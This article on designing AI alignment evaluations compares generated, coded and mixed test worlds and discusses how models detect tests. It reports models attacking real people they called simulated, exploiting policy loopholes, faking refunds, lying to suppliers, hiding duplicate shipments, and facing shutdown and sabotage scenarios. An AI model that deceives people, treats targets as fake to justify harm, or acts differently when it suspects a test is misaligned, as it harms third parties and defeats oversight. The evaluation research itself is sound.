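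If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. This is easy in a generated world because the conversation is the only record. In a coded world, the program would also have to restore the database. At the end, another model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and researchers read the most worrying examples.

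Anthropic's first published trial covered 14 models and 111 seeds. In some conversations, target models tried to report wrongdoing at a fictional company. Anthropic then varied the details and found that some models did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. With coded environments, each new variation could have required new documents and perhaps new tools.

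The drawback is that the auditor may also change other details. If it invents a strict manager in one run and a careless one in the next, a difference in the target's behaviour could be due to the manager.

### Planning the scenario in advance

Researchers tried to fix this in 2026 by preparing a detailed "blueprint" for each audit. They were testing whether an AI agent would secretly sabotage AI safety research it had been asked to help with. They also thought Petri's auditor had too much to do at once, since it had to keep an imaginary workplace consistent while deciding how to test the target.

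Several language models first suggested situations that would give an agent an opportunity for sabotage. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each suggestion into a one- or two-page story describing the agent's work, the important files and the human oversight. A second model reviewed the story for coherence and realism. The system then expanded the story into a blueprint containing the target's instructions and tools, descriptions of the workspace files, and directions for the auditor.

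The experiment compared two variants of Petri. In the baseline, the auditor received a short summary of the blueprint and invented the rest, although it could consult the instructions and tools of a real coding assistant. In the blueprint variant, the program loaded the target's instructions and tools automatically, and the auditor received the relevant parts of the blueprint. The auditor could no longer create tools or rewrite the target's instructions.

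The researchers ran each of 16 scenarios five times with each variant, for 160 audits. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the target, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. Nobody edited the 16 blueprints by hand.

The blueprints made the repeats much more alike. The workspace had the same folders and files each time, the contents were similar, and the auditor played a consistent character. In the baseline, the task, the opportunity for sabotage and how hard the auditor pushed could all change between repeats. The researchers said five baseline repeats were more like five different audits on one topic. They based this on the transcripts and gave no numerical measure of consistency.

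The researchers found no clear sabotage in either variant. In one baseline audit, the target considered mislabelling data to corrupt a training process, then decided to do the task as instructed. This happened before the auditor had interacted with the target, so they couldn't attribute the behaviour to the difference between the variants.

In many of the other suspicious baseline audits, the auditor had nudged the target towards sabotage. With blueprints, the target more often chose the suspicious behaviour itself. In one audit, it left out an outlying test result that would have triggered a safety threshold. This looked like sabotage at first, but the target's instructions allowed the exclusion, and the target had disclosed it in its report.

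In three of the 80 baseline audits and none of the 80 blueprint audits, the target voiced suspicion that it was being tested. If such remarks were equally likely in both variants, all three would still occur in the baseline audits about one time in eight. The blueprints also changed several things at once, including the target's tools and the auditor's behaviour, so even a larger difference wouldn't show which change was responsible. Other researchers have measured Petri's realism more directly by having judges compare its transcripts with real ones.

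A blueprint fixes the setting but doesn't keep the state in code. It could specify a balance of 10,000 euros and a 5,000-euro approval threshold, but the auditor would have to work out the balance after each order and remember it. The researchers also had no specific action that a program could check for, so they had to filter the transcripts with language models and then read the suspicious ones themselves. They acknowledge that the filtering may have discarded some real cases.

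### How many repeats are enough?

Comparable repeats matter because misbehaviour can be rare. If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in five repeats is only about 23%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 repeats. These figures assume that every run is a fresh attempt at the same test, and Petri's baseline doesn't provide that.

Yao and colleagues have a measure for this, called pass^k, which estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c out of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

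pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. In a safety test, success could mean following the rules. An agent that followed them in nine out of ten runs would have an estimated 50% chance of breaking none in five runs. In Yao and colleagues' shop tasks, GPT-4o had about a 61% chance of succeeding on a single attempt, but only about a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts.

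Coded state makes such figures easier to interpret because every run starts from the same database, and any variation comes from the agent and the people a model simulates. A blueprint guarantees only a similar start, because the auditor may answer the same tool call differently in two runs.

### Which questions need an exact record?

Coded state is worth building when the verdict depends on amounts, permissions, or the order of events, especially if testers want to know how often a behavior occurs. It adds much less when the possible harm is in the model's words. An auditor doesn't need a database to test whether a model flatters its user or encourages a delusion, and building one would only slow the search for new problems.

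Many workplace tests involve both kinds of question. For the laptop purchase, they could be divided as follows.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent exceed the limit without approval? | Orders and approvals, with their times | Code |
| Did it try to and get blocked? | Its tool calls, and the orders and approvals at that moment | Code |
| Could it have known the day's total? | The tool results and messages it had received | Code for exact figures, a reader for hints in emails |
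| Did it lie to the accountant? | Its message and the actual orders | A reader who has the coded record |
| Did it pressure the manager into approving? | The emails | A reader |
| Did it split the order to avoid the rule? | Its reasoning and messages, and the timing of the orders | A reader, often with some doubt |

The reader can be a person or a language model. In a generated world, the reader would have only the transcript to judge whether the agent lied. If the agent had ordered six laptops but a simulated tool reported three, the agent would be passing on the tool's mistake when it repeated that figure to the accountant. The reader would need the true number to recognise this.

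## Does a split make the world more or less believable to the model?

A test can record everything an agent does and still give the wrong idea of how it would behave at work. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for approval only because it suspects a test. The approvals list would look perfect, but the agent might split the order if it had a real budget and supplier. The choice between a generated, coded or split world therefore depends partly on which one agents are most likely to believe is real.

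Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model more careful, though. In *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), models advised or controlled a robot and were given instructions that sounded harmless but were dangerous in that scene. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. But in one episode it reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid. Models can also misbehave less in more realistic tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* mentions an audit of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to near zero once the researchers made the environments more realistic and nudged the agents less.

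No published experiment seems to have run the same safety test in a generated, a split and a coded world and measured how believable each is. The evidence comes instead from attempts to make generated worlds more realistic, and from mistakes agents have noticed in generated and coded worlds.

### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of evaluation awareness. Task-driven awareness comes from what the agent has to do, and environment-driven awareness comes from its surroundings, such as the user's messages and the tool results. In the laptop example, an agent might find it suspicious that the order needs approval but would fall under the threshold if split in two. This task cue would be there however good the purchasing software was. A balance that changes overnight for no reason is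 an environment cue. Coded state can prevent inconsistencies like this, but it can't remove the task cue.

The researchers measured the effect of the environment by keeping the tasks ordinary. They took records of UK AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise each task. Petri's auditor then recreated these tasks with a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code's, but it still made up the tool results. When shown a simulated session beside a real one, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulation. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

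A world with invented tool results could therefore pass for real, at least on everyday coding tasks and with models from 2025. The models were much better at recognizing the simulation when the tasks gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often cited the high stakes in their reasoning.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be representative when cues in the task make the agent suspicious, because the agent will also be suspicious if it meets the same tasks in real use. This argument works well for a purchase slightly over a spending limit, which is common in offices. It is less reassuring for sabotage at an AI company, because few models yet do work with such high stakes.

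Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives three examples of avoidable environment cues: implausible user behaviour, inconsistent tool responses, and obviously planted opportunities for misbehaviour. Only the inconsistent responses are a record-keeping problem that a split could fix directly.

Anthropic addressed all three by rewriting its scenarios and adding a second model that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took less drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the opportunities came later, among mundane material, and some models missed them. A purchasing test could have the same problem if the email about the approval rule were buried under forty others. In a coded inbox, the tester could at least check whether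 the agent had opened that email.

### How to measure whether a test looks real

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions being tested, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also ask a model to rate how real a transcript looks, though these ratings can be wrong. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently rated some genuine coding sessions as tests.

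They used the realism win rate instead. A judging model reads a test transcript and a real one, knowing that one is a test, and ranks them by realism. After many such pairs:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the test as the real one / all pairs

A judge that can't tell the difference and guesses will give a win rate of about 50%. UK AISI's 62% accuracy corresponds to a win rate of 38%. The rate can also exceed 50%. In one experiment in *Improving Evaluation Realism*, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged ordinary Petri audits to be real 66% of the time, which probably reflects Haiku 4.5's judgment more than the audits' realism.

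The result depends heavily on which real transcripts are used. Kissane and colleagues used a set of 25 coding sessions by one of the researchers and a second set of 30 sessions that also included harmful requests and users in vulnerable situations. The coding sessions had lower stakes than a typical audit, so a judge could often identify the test just by picking the more dangerous transcript.

When the researchers compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked the harmful requests as less realistic than the ordinary coding sessions. Even a perfect simulation of a harmful request might therefore be judged more realistic than ordinary work less than 50% of the time. A fair comparison for the purchasing test would need records of real agents handling awkward purchases, which may be hard to find.

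The judge also has an easier job than the agent. It knows that one of the two transcripts is a test and can read both to the end, while the agent has to become suspicious on its own, partway through the task. A low win rate shows that a model can recognise the test, but not that it did so while working. *Improving Evaluation Realism* treats the win rate as closer to an upper limit on evaluation awareness, and unprompted remarks about testing as a lower limit.

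### Real materials in a generated world

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They tried this approach on five debugging scenarios that test for reward hacking, which here means cheating to pass a test. Each codebase had a real bug and a test that no legitimate fix could pass, and the user asked the agent not to change the tests. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge.

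Over 50 audits, the real materials raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the more realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. Perhaps neither model changes its behaviour when it suspects a test. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is being tested, in which case a win rate of 33% could still be too low to reveal the difference.

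The materials helped much less in a scenario where the agent learned that a newer model was about to replace it and had a chance to block its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near 0% with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%. Adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%, so the task itself seems to have been the main sign that the scenario was a test.

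Kissane and colleagues also looked at why the judge recognised the tests in one of the reward-hacking scenarios. With real materials, the judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" much less often, and flagged unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. But it flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, which the researchers think is probably because the richer environments were harder for the auditor to keep track of.

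This is the best evidence that a split would help. If a program held the real codebase and ran the tests, the auditor wouldn't have to track the extra files. The increase was small, though, and came from one scenario and one judge.

Real materials were less useful for imitating people. The researchers gave the auditor many genuine messages from users in unusual or vulnerable situations as inspiration for five chat scenarios, and saw no substantial improvement. A split world would still need a model to write the manager's and the supplier's emails, so it would have the same weakness.

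### Real software around invented results

The September 2026 paper *Improving Evaluation Realism* tested two further methods. One, called DISH, runs the target inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, and intercepts the messages between them. An agent harness is the program that surrounds a model in a product and supplies its instructions, tools and automatic reminders. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results.

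This is almost the reverse of a split environment. Real software supplies the fixed text around the task, while the auditor still invents the files' contents and what each command does.

The other method, critique refinement, revises the auditor's text. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the target model explains what makes it look like part of a test. The auditor rewrites the draft, and another copy of the target picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiments, the auditor prepared four drafts at every turn and refined each twice, and a knockout tournament then selected one of the four winners.

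The researchers tested refinement on 149 general scenarios and the real harness on 24 coding scenarios. Each cell in the table gives the realism win rate for ordinary Petri, then the rate with the new method.

| Target model | With critique refinement | With a real harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
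| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Refinement roughly tripled the rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and raised it by an even larger factor for GPT-5.5, but every rate stayed well below 50%. The gains from the harness were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Using both methods gave the highest rate for every model in the coding scenarios. Refinement also made the targets voice suspicion less often, but the harness alone didn't.

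Refinement can pull an audit away from its purpose, because the features that make a good test often look unrealistic. The effect was largest for GPT-5.5. Only 9% of its criticisms reflected the test's purpose, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. In a purchasing test, the auditor might rewrite the manager's messages until they were lifelike but no longer mentioned the approval rule. A split world would limit this drift, since the budget, prices and threshold would stay the same however often the auditor rewrote an email.

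The models also behaved differently in the more realistic audits. Opus 4.8 more often skipped required approvals and reported actions it hadn't performed, partly because the realistic instructions introduced approval steps and the tasks ran longer. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. Its earlier behaviour had depended on blunt orders and having no one to turn to, both of which were rare in the more realistic audits.

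To see how much of the remaining gap came from the environment, the researchers recreated 50 real Claude Code sessions, starting each from the user's first message. Even with an ordinary task, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, much worse than UK AISI's 38%. One plausible reason is that newer models are better at spotting a simulation, but the two studies also used different sessions and setups.

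A split could help most with this gap, because the tool results in these recreations were still invented. But the auditor also wrote the user's later messages, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap real tool results would close.

Another option is to use real tools. In some audits for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the models could act in a real environment, so the auditor didn't have to simulate every tool result. This removes contradictions from the real parts of the world, but someone has to prepare the environment before the audit, as with a coded world.

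### Coded worlds have their own giveaways

A coded world can be perfectly consistent and still look fake. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a lunar habitat, using a modified version of BioSim, a simulator that originated in NASA research. In early runs the agents worked out that they were in a simulation, and their reports gave the reasons:

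| What the agent noticed | How Habdank fixed it |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings were zero at the start because the plant had never run | The plant now runs for 24 simulated hours before the agent takes over |
| Timestamps counted up from zero | Realistic calendar dates |
| The crew had placeholder names | Names of living astronauts |
| Two readings in one shift had the same time | Each tool call moves the clock forward slightly |
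| Sensor names and reporting style matched BioSim | Realistic equipment names, with BioSim's conventions hidden |

Ordinary bugs also caused trouble. Crew members could briefly vanish from their compartments, and displayed units sometimes did not match the controls. One agent opened files outside its workspace, which a fully generated world does not have, and found the attack text labelled as test material. It then refused to follow the text.

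A purchasing world could easily contain most of the same mistakes. An account might have no transactions before this morning, every supplier might reply in the same second, and the manager might be called "Manager One". An agent might also recognise a public benchmark from its tool names.

After the fixes, agents almost stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, using the relevant words in only three reports across 672 episodes. But in the episodes where Habdank could also see the models' reasoning, Grok 4.7 used a word such as "simulation" before any attack message arrived in 75% of them, usually during its first shift, and Grok 4.6 did so in 8%. A tester who read only the reports would have missed this and thought the problem solved. The reasoning counts are only a rough guide, since a model might use the word while thinking about how the plant works.

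Good physical modelling also had at least one benefit. An agent that refused the attack cited the plant's physical consistency as a reason to disbelieve the attack. A generated habitat might not have been consistent enough to provide that evidence, because the oxygen, carbon dioxide and equipment readings had to fit together over several days.

Alt's robot simulator suggests that a coded world doesn't have to look perfect to be believable. Its camera images weren't photorealistic, yet models rarely remarked that the world was simulated. Among episodes with visible reasoning, models seemed to suspect a test in 6% of those where they controlled a robot step by step, compared with 19% of those where they gave a single answer. The simulator may not explain this difference, because the two kinds of episode differed in many ways and most of the episodes with signs of suspicion came from DeepSeek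 V4.1 Flash. In early versions of the benchmark, models often suspected a test when they met the hazard immediately. Alt therefore put one or two ordinary tasks before the hazard, a change that would work in any kind of world.

### Which giveaways would a split remove?

A frozen clock in a coded world affects every run, but a developer only has to fix it once. An auditor's errors can change between runs, so it may lose track of a file in one run, then get the file right in the next but lose track of an order.

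Stronger models seem to be getting better at catching such errors. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises in which other language models wrote every tool result (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). The model correctly pointed out several mistakes, including a bug in the code of an invented web page.

The researchers responded by giving the auditor simple tools for the things it got wrong, such as hashes. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and anyone with the same file can check it. A language model can write something that looks like a hash, but it can't reliably calculate the right one. Using code for this is a small step towards a split environment. The researchers also told the auditor to watch for complaints about errors, and gave it more turns so that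 it could correct them.

Even so, in a later UK AISI evaluation of the same kind, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in less than 10%. UK AISI calls this kind of recognition "simulation awareness".

Some of GPT-6 Astra's complaints were wrong, however. It claimed that one hash was probably fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the hash did have 64. More accurate tool results wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

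The effect of a split would differ from one giveaway to another:

| Giveaway | Likely effect of a split |
|---|---|
| Balances, files or orders that contradict earlier results | Removes it for every fact that the code stores |
| Wrong hashes, totals or dates | Removes it if code calculates them |
| Frozen clocks and empty histories | Can introduce it, until developers fix the code |
| Placeholder names and identical emails | Reduces it, because a model can write varied text |
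| Implausible users | Changes little, because a model still plays them |
| Emails that disagree with the tools | Can introduce it |
| A task that looks like a trap | Changes nothing |

Disagreement between emails and tools is the giveaway most specific to a split. Suppose a supplier played by a model offers a 5% discount, but the purchasing code has no discounts and charges the full 7,200 euros. Real suppliers make billing mistakes, so one such case might pass unnoticed. If no promise made by email ever took effect, the agent would soon have reason to doubt that the office was real.

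A split should therefore make a world more believable to a strong model in a long task with many checkable facts, provided the text agrees with the code. It would make much less difference in a short chat, where there is little to contradict. In scenarios like the shutdown test, rewriting the story is likely to help more than changing the software.

### When a model calls real people simulated

A model can also mistake real people and systems for simulated ones. During UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, a few agents took actions against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. UK AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by an uninvolved person. It called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were simulated.

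Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated the situation with simulated tool results, so nobody was at risk. To the notes that Mythos 5 was working from, they added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually answered correctly when asked directly whether it would be attacking someone real. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

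The researchers also asked models whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 invalid reasons that the models gave for answering no. Mythos 5 often cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which many real programmers also use. In 12% of its answers it cited the date being 2026, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. All the invalid reasons supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it carry on with its task.

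In about 1% of answers, Mythos 5 cited agreement on dates between independent sources as a sign of a high-quality simulation. This is especially relevant to a split because consistent records can't convince a model that the world is real if it treats consistency as suspicious.

The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this main analysis because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the results. They included it in a broader evaluation of eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, where it attempted the most serious kind of attack in 32% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5.

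Järviniemi and colleagues describe two ways awareness could distort such figures. The test would overstate the danger if a model attacked more readily because it believed its targets were fake, and understate it if the model held back because it realised someone was testing its conduct. Several newer Anthropic models attempted the attack in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their conduct, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

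They still recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made the same claim when dealing with real people, and OpenAI has reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. A model that harms only targets it considers fake is therefore dangerous if it too readily assumes that targets are fake. The attacks also broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not the targets were real.

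In a separate investigation of its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It then recreated one incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The two newer models took that action only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to the real world.

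The two positions are compatible. Misbehaviour in a world the model doesn't believe is real is good evidence that it will break a rule under some conditions, but poor evidence of how often it would do so at work. Such tests can also show what changes the behaviour. When Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 4 of 49 runs instead of 26 of 50. In Habdank's habitat, Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation in five of six episodes when the attack came through a trusted channel and in five of six when it came from a peer. It switched off life support in all six trusted-channel episodes and in none of the peer episodes, so mentioning a simulation didn't determine what it did.

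Suppose the purchasing agent concludes that the supplier is probably fake because the balance changed overnight, and so it splits the laptop order. In a split world, the tester can look up every balance the agent saw. If the balance did change without a transaction, the test world gave the agent a reason to doubt, and the tester should fix the fault and rerun the test. If the balance never changed, the agent made up its reason, and it might do the same with a real supplier.

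## Can an agent exploit the boundary between rules and text?

An agent that splits an order and says the bank balance looked wrong may be making an excuse, or it may have noticed a real fault in the test world. When an environment separates coded rules from generated text, such faults can appear at any boundary between them. The purchasing world could have at least five kinds of boundary.

| Seam | Example |
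|---|---|
| The text reports a change that the state lacks | A supplier's email says the manager has approved the laptops, but the approvals table is empty |
| The state changes and no text reports it | The code deducts a delivery fee that no invoice or message mentions |
| The code permits what the written policy forbids | The order form accepts a 7,200-euro order without approval |
| The rules don't cover the action | The agent asks to lease the laptops, and the tool returns nothing or a model makes up the terms |
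| The scorer reads the text when it should read the state | The agent's final report mentions an approval that never existed, and the judge passes the run |

Some mismatches between the rules and the text are deliberate, such as an unenforced policy or a planted false email. Testers have difficulty telling whether an agent exploited a mismatch, was misled by it, or found a legitimate solution that the designers overlooked.

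### An approval that exists only in an email

Suppose the agent asks a supplier for a quote on six laptops. A language model plays the supplier, and its reply ends, "Your manager has already approved this, so we can ship today." The approvals table is empty, but the agent orders the laptops.

This is a fair test if the designers planted the sentence and the agent could check that it was false. The agent would need a policy stating that only an entry in the approvals table counts as approval, and a tool for reading the table. Real offices receive mistaken and fraudulent emails, and a supplier has an interest in closing a sale.

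The airline section of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, has tasks of this kind. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration of a product that enforces policies on agents, describes a customer who claims to have booked that morning, although the reservation is 13 days old. In another task, the customer lies about having insurance. The lies are part of the scenario, so every agent gets the same ones.

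If the narrator model made up the approval in the supplier's email to keep the conversation going, and the agent couldn't check it, the fault lies with the narrator. The agent would be even harder to blame if the email came from the manager's own address, since most employees would accept that as approval.

Some cases fall in between. If the narrator invented the approval email but the agent could have looked up the approval, the purchase still suggests that the agent is careless. But testers shouldn't combine that run with runs that had no such email when calculating a violation rate, because the agents faced different temptations.

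The agent's own earlier messages matter too. If it had told the supplier that the manager approved, the model writing the supplier's emails may have repeated the claim. By then citing the supplier's email as proof of approval, the agent would be using its own claim as evidence. A tester who read only the last two emails would miss this.

### A permitted way around the airline's policy

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how the model failed some τ²-bench tasks by being resourceful. In these tasks, an airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy reservations. An agent had to refuse such changes to pass, but Opus 4.5 found two ways to give customers what they wanted.

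One workaround was to cancel the reservation and make a new one for the desired dates, on the reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". The other relied on a rule that lets basic economy passengers change their cabin class. Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer to a class that allows flight changes, then changed the flights. It sometimes considered moving the customer back to the cheaper class afterwards.

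Anthropic thinks sympathy for the customers motivated this behaviour. When one simulated customer needed to travel after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking."

The upgrade looks like a legitimate workaround if the customer pays the difference and keeps the better ticket. A real airline might be pleased with the sale. Downgrading again is harder to defend, because the upgrade then serves only to get around the restriction. In either case, the agent used steps the policy allowed and didn't have to lie to anyone.

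Anthropic then revised the policy to state explicitly that it was meant to prevent every route to a modification, and Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. This is good evidence that the model had been relying on the policy's wording and would respect the airline's intention once the policy made it clear. A purchasing test could use the same method. If the policy required approval only for "any order over 5,000 euros", an agent might split the laptops into two orders and treat this as compliant. The tester could add that the rule applies to the day's total and see whether the agent still splits the order.

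Anthropic also fixed the loopholes in the airline tasks, along with other errors in their setup and scoring. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70% to 77.4%, so two models that had scored almost the same were now about ten points apart. The loopholes may account for only part of the change, since Anthropic fixed other errors too. Anthropic advised against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

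The original τ-bench had similar problems. A cleaned version of its airline section, described on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. Some of the other 24 had vague instructions, wrong passenger details in the answer key, or past dates that made the requested action impossible. In others, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy didn't let it cancel. An agent could pass such a task only by ignoring the policy.

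Checking the final state therefore doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. The code can compare two databases correctly and still mark the right behaviour as wrong if someone wrote the wrong target state.

### Goods that hadn't arrived yet

In Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business, an honest error can easily look like misconduct. When an agent orders goods by email, it receives a confirmation with an expected delivery date. The program adds the goods to the stock record on that date, but sometimes later in the day. The agent receives a second email when the goods are available.

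Backlund and Petersson found that agents often assumed stock had arrived as soon as the expected delivery date came. That morning, an agent would tell its assistant, a second model that handles physical tasks, to fill the machine. The assistant would report an error because the stock record was still empty. Many of the agents never recovered, although they only had to wait a few hours.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then wrote to the supplier every day with growing threats, and finally demanded $30,926.50, including a refund of $272.50 for goods that were in its storage by then. The order of events shows that the agent was confused, though someone who read only the emails and the final stock record could take this for attempted fraud.

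In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrote emails announcing that the business had closed because of the same misunderstanding. The simulation has no rule for closing a business, so the program kept charging the daily fee of two dollars. The agent thought it had shut the business down, so it called the charges a cybercrime and tried to report them to the FBI. The code was consistent throughout, but the agent got no message that its announcement had no effect.

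Both models date from 2024, and current ones run the business far better. They would probably handle a late delivery but could still misread a less obvious mismatch between an email and a database.

### Lying to a supplier that can't check

Newer models have treated Vending-Bench's suppliers and customers worse, and confusion is less likely to be the reason. Andon Labs, which develops the benchmark, has reported deception in several generations of models.

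Claude Opus 4.6 won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from that company, when it had also bought from competitors, according to Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' findings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 inventing a cheaper offer from a rival distributor. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

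The false claims of loyalty and rival offers exploit the boundary between rules and text. In the original design, code records the agent's purchases, but the published description doesn't mention giving that record to the model that plays the supplier. If the model doesn't have it, a false statement about past orders can lead to a lower price, which the program then charges, so the lie changes the world state.

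A real supplier could check its sales records to see whether a customer had ever ordered 500 units a month, so the 40% discount may exaggerate how well this lie would work in business. But a real supplier often couldn't check an invented rival offer either. In both cases, the agent's willingness to lie is informative regardless of what the lie earned.

If a bug in the delivery code created the duplicate shipments, Andon Labs should fix it, and the extra profit shouldn't count as business skill. But the agent would still have chosen to hide them. Designers could test honesty fairly by adding duplicates deliberately and giving the agent an easy way to report them.

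The instructions probably contribute to this behaviour. The Vending-Bench 2 system prompt tells the agent that its main goal is to maximise profits and that only its final bank balance counts. But the prompt doesn't tell it to lie, and many human sales staff work under similar targets.

### When honesty only costs money

Vending-Bench simulates its customers partly in code and partly in text, which creates another boundary between the two. Code determines how much customers buy. For each product, the program compares the agent's price with a reference price and adjusts the normal level of sales. If a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by 15%, for example, a product that normally sells 20 units a day will sell about 17. The program then adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random variation.

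This formula from the original benchmark has no term for reputation. Vending-Bench 2 added unhappy customers who write to demand refunds, but its description of what drives sales still mentions only factors such as price, season and weather. If the newer version has no reputation rule either, complaints don't affect later sales, and an agent scores higher by ignoring refund demands than by paying them.

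Several models have behaved as though they knew this. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 earned a then-record $8,017.59, partly by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. In its year-end review, the model listed avoiding refunds as a successful strategy. Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six runs of the competitive version, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

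A judge that saw only the emails might praise Opus 4.6 for the false refund, and a program that checked only the bank balance would reward it for keeping the money.

It is harder to know what Fable 5's remark implies about its behaviour with real customers. Andon Labs also found that it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to get it to. They tentatively suggest that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct. If so, the model would deceive more in a world where suppliers can't check anything than in one where they sometimes can.

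Agents can also learn the rules from outside the test. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the published paper that every product had a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price sensitivity. It also suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and that customer complaints were test questions. But according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, the model came only twelfth. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Knowing the form of the sales rule evidently didn't lead to large profits, perhaps because the paper doesn't give the numbers for each product and most of the profit depends on dealing with suppliers.

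### Error, ingenuity or exploitation?

These cases suggest that testers should look at what the agent knew, and whether it misled anyone. The profit alone is a poor guide.

| What the agent did | What it seems to have known | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened a supplier over goods already delivered | The stock record was empty when it last looked | Honest error |
| Upgraded a ticket in order to change the flights | The policy prohibited direct changes but allowed each step | Ingenuity, or a loophole if it then downgraded the ticket |
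| Said it had processed a refund | It had paid nothing, and later counted unpaid refunds as savings | Deliberate deception |
| Quoted a rival's lower price | No rival had made the offer | Deliberate deception that takes advantage of a seam |

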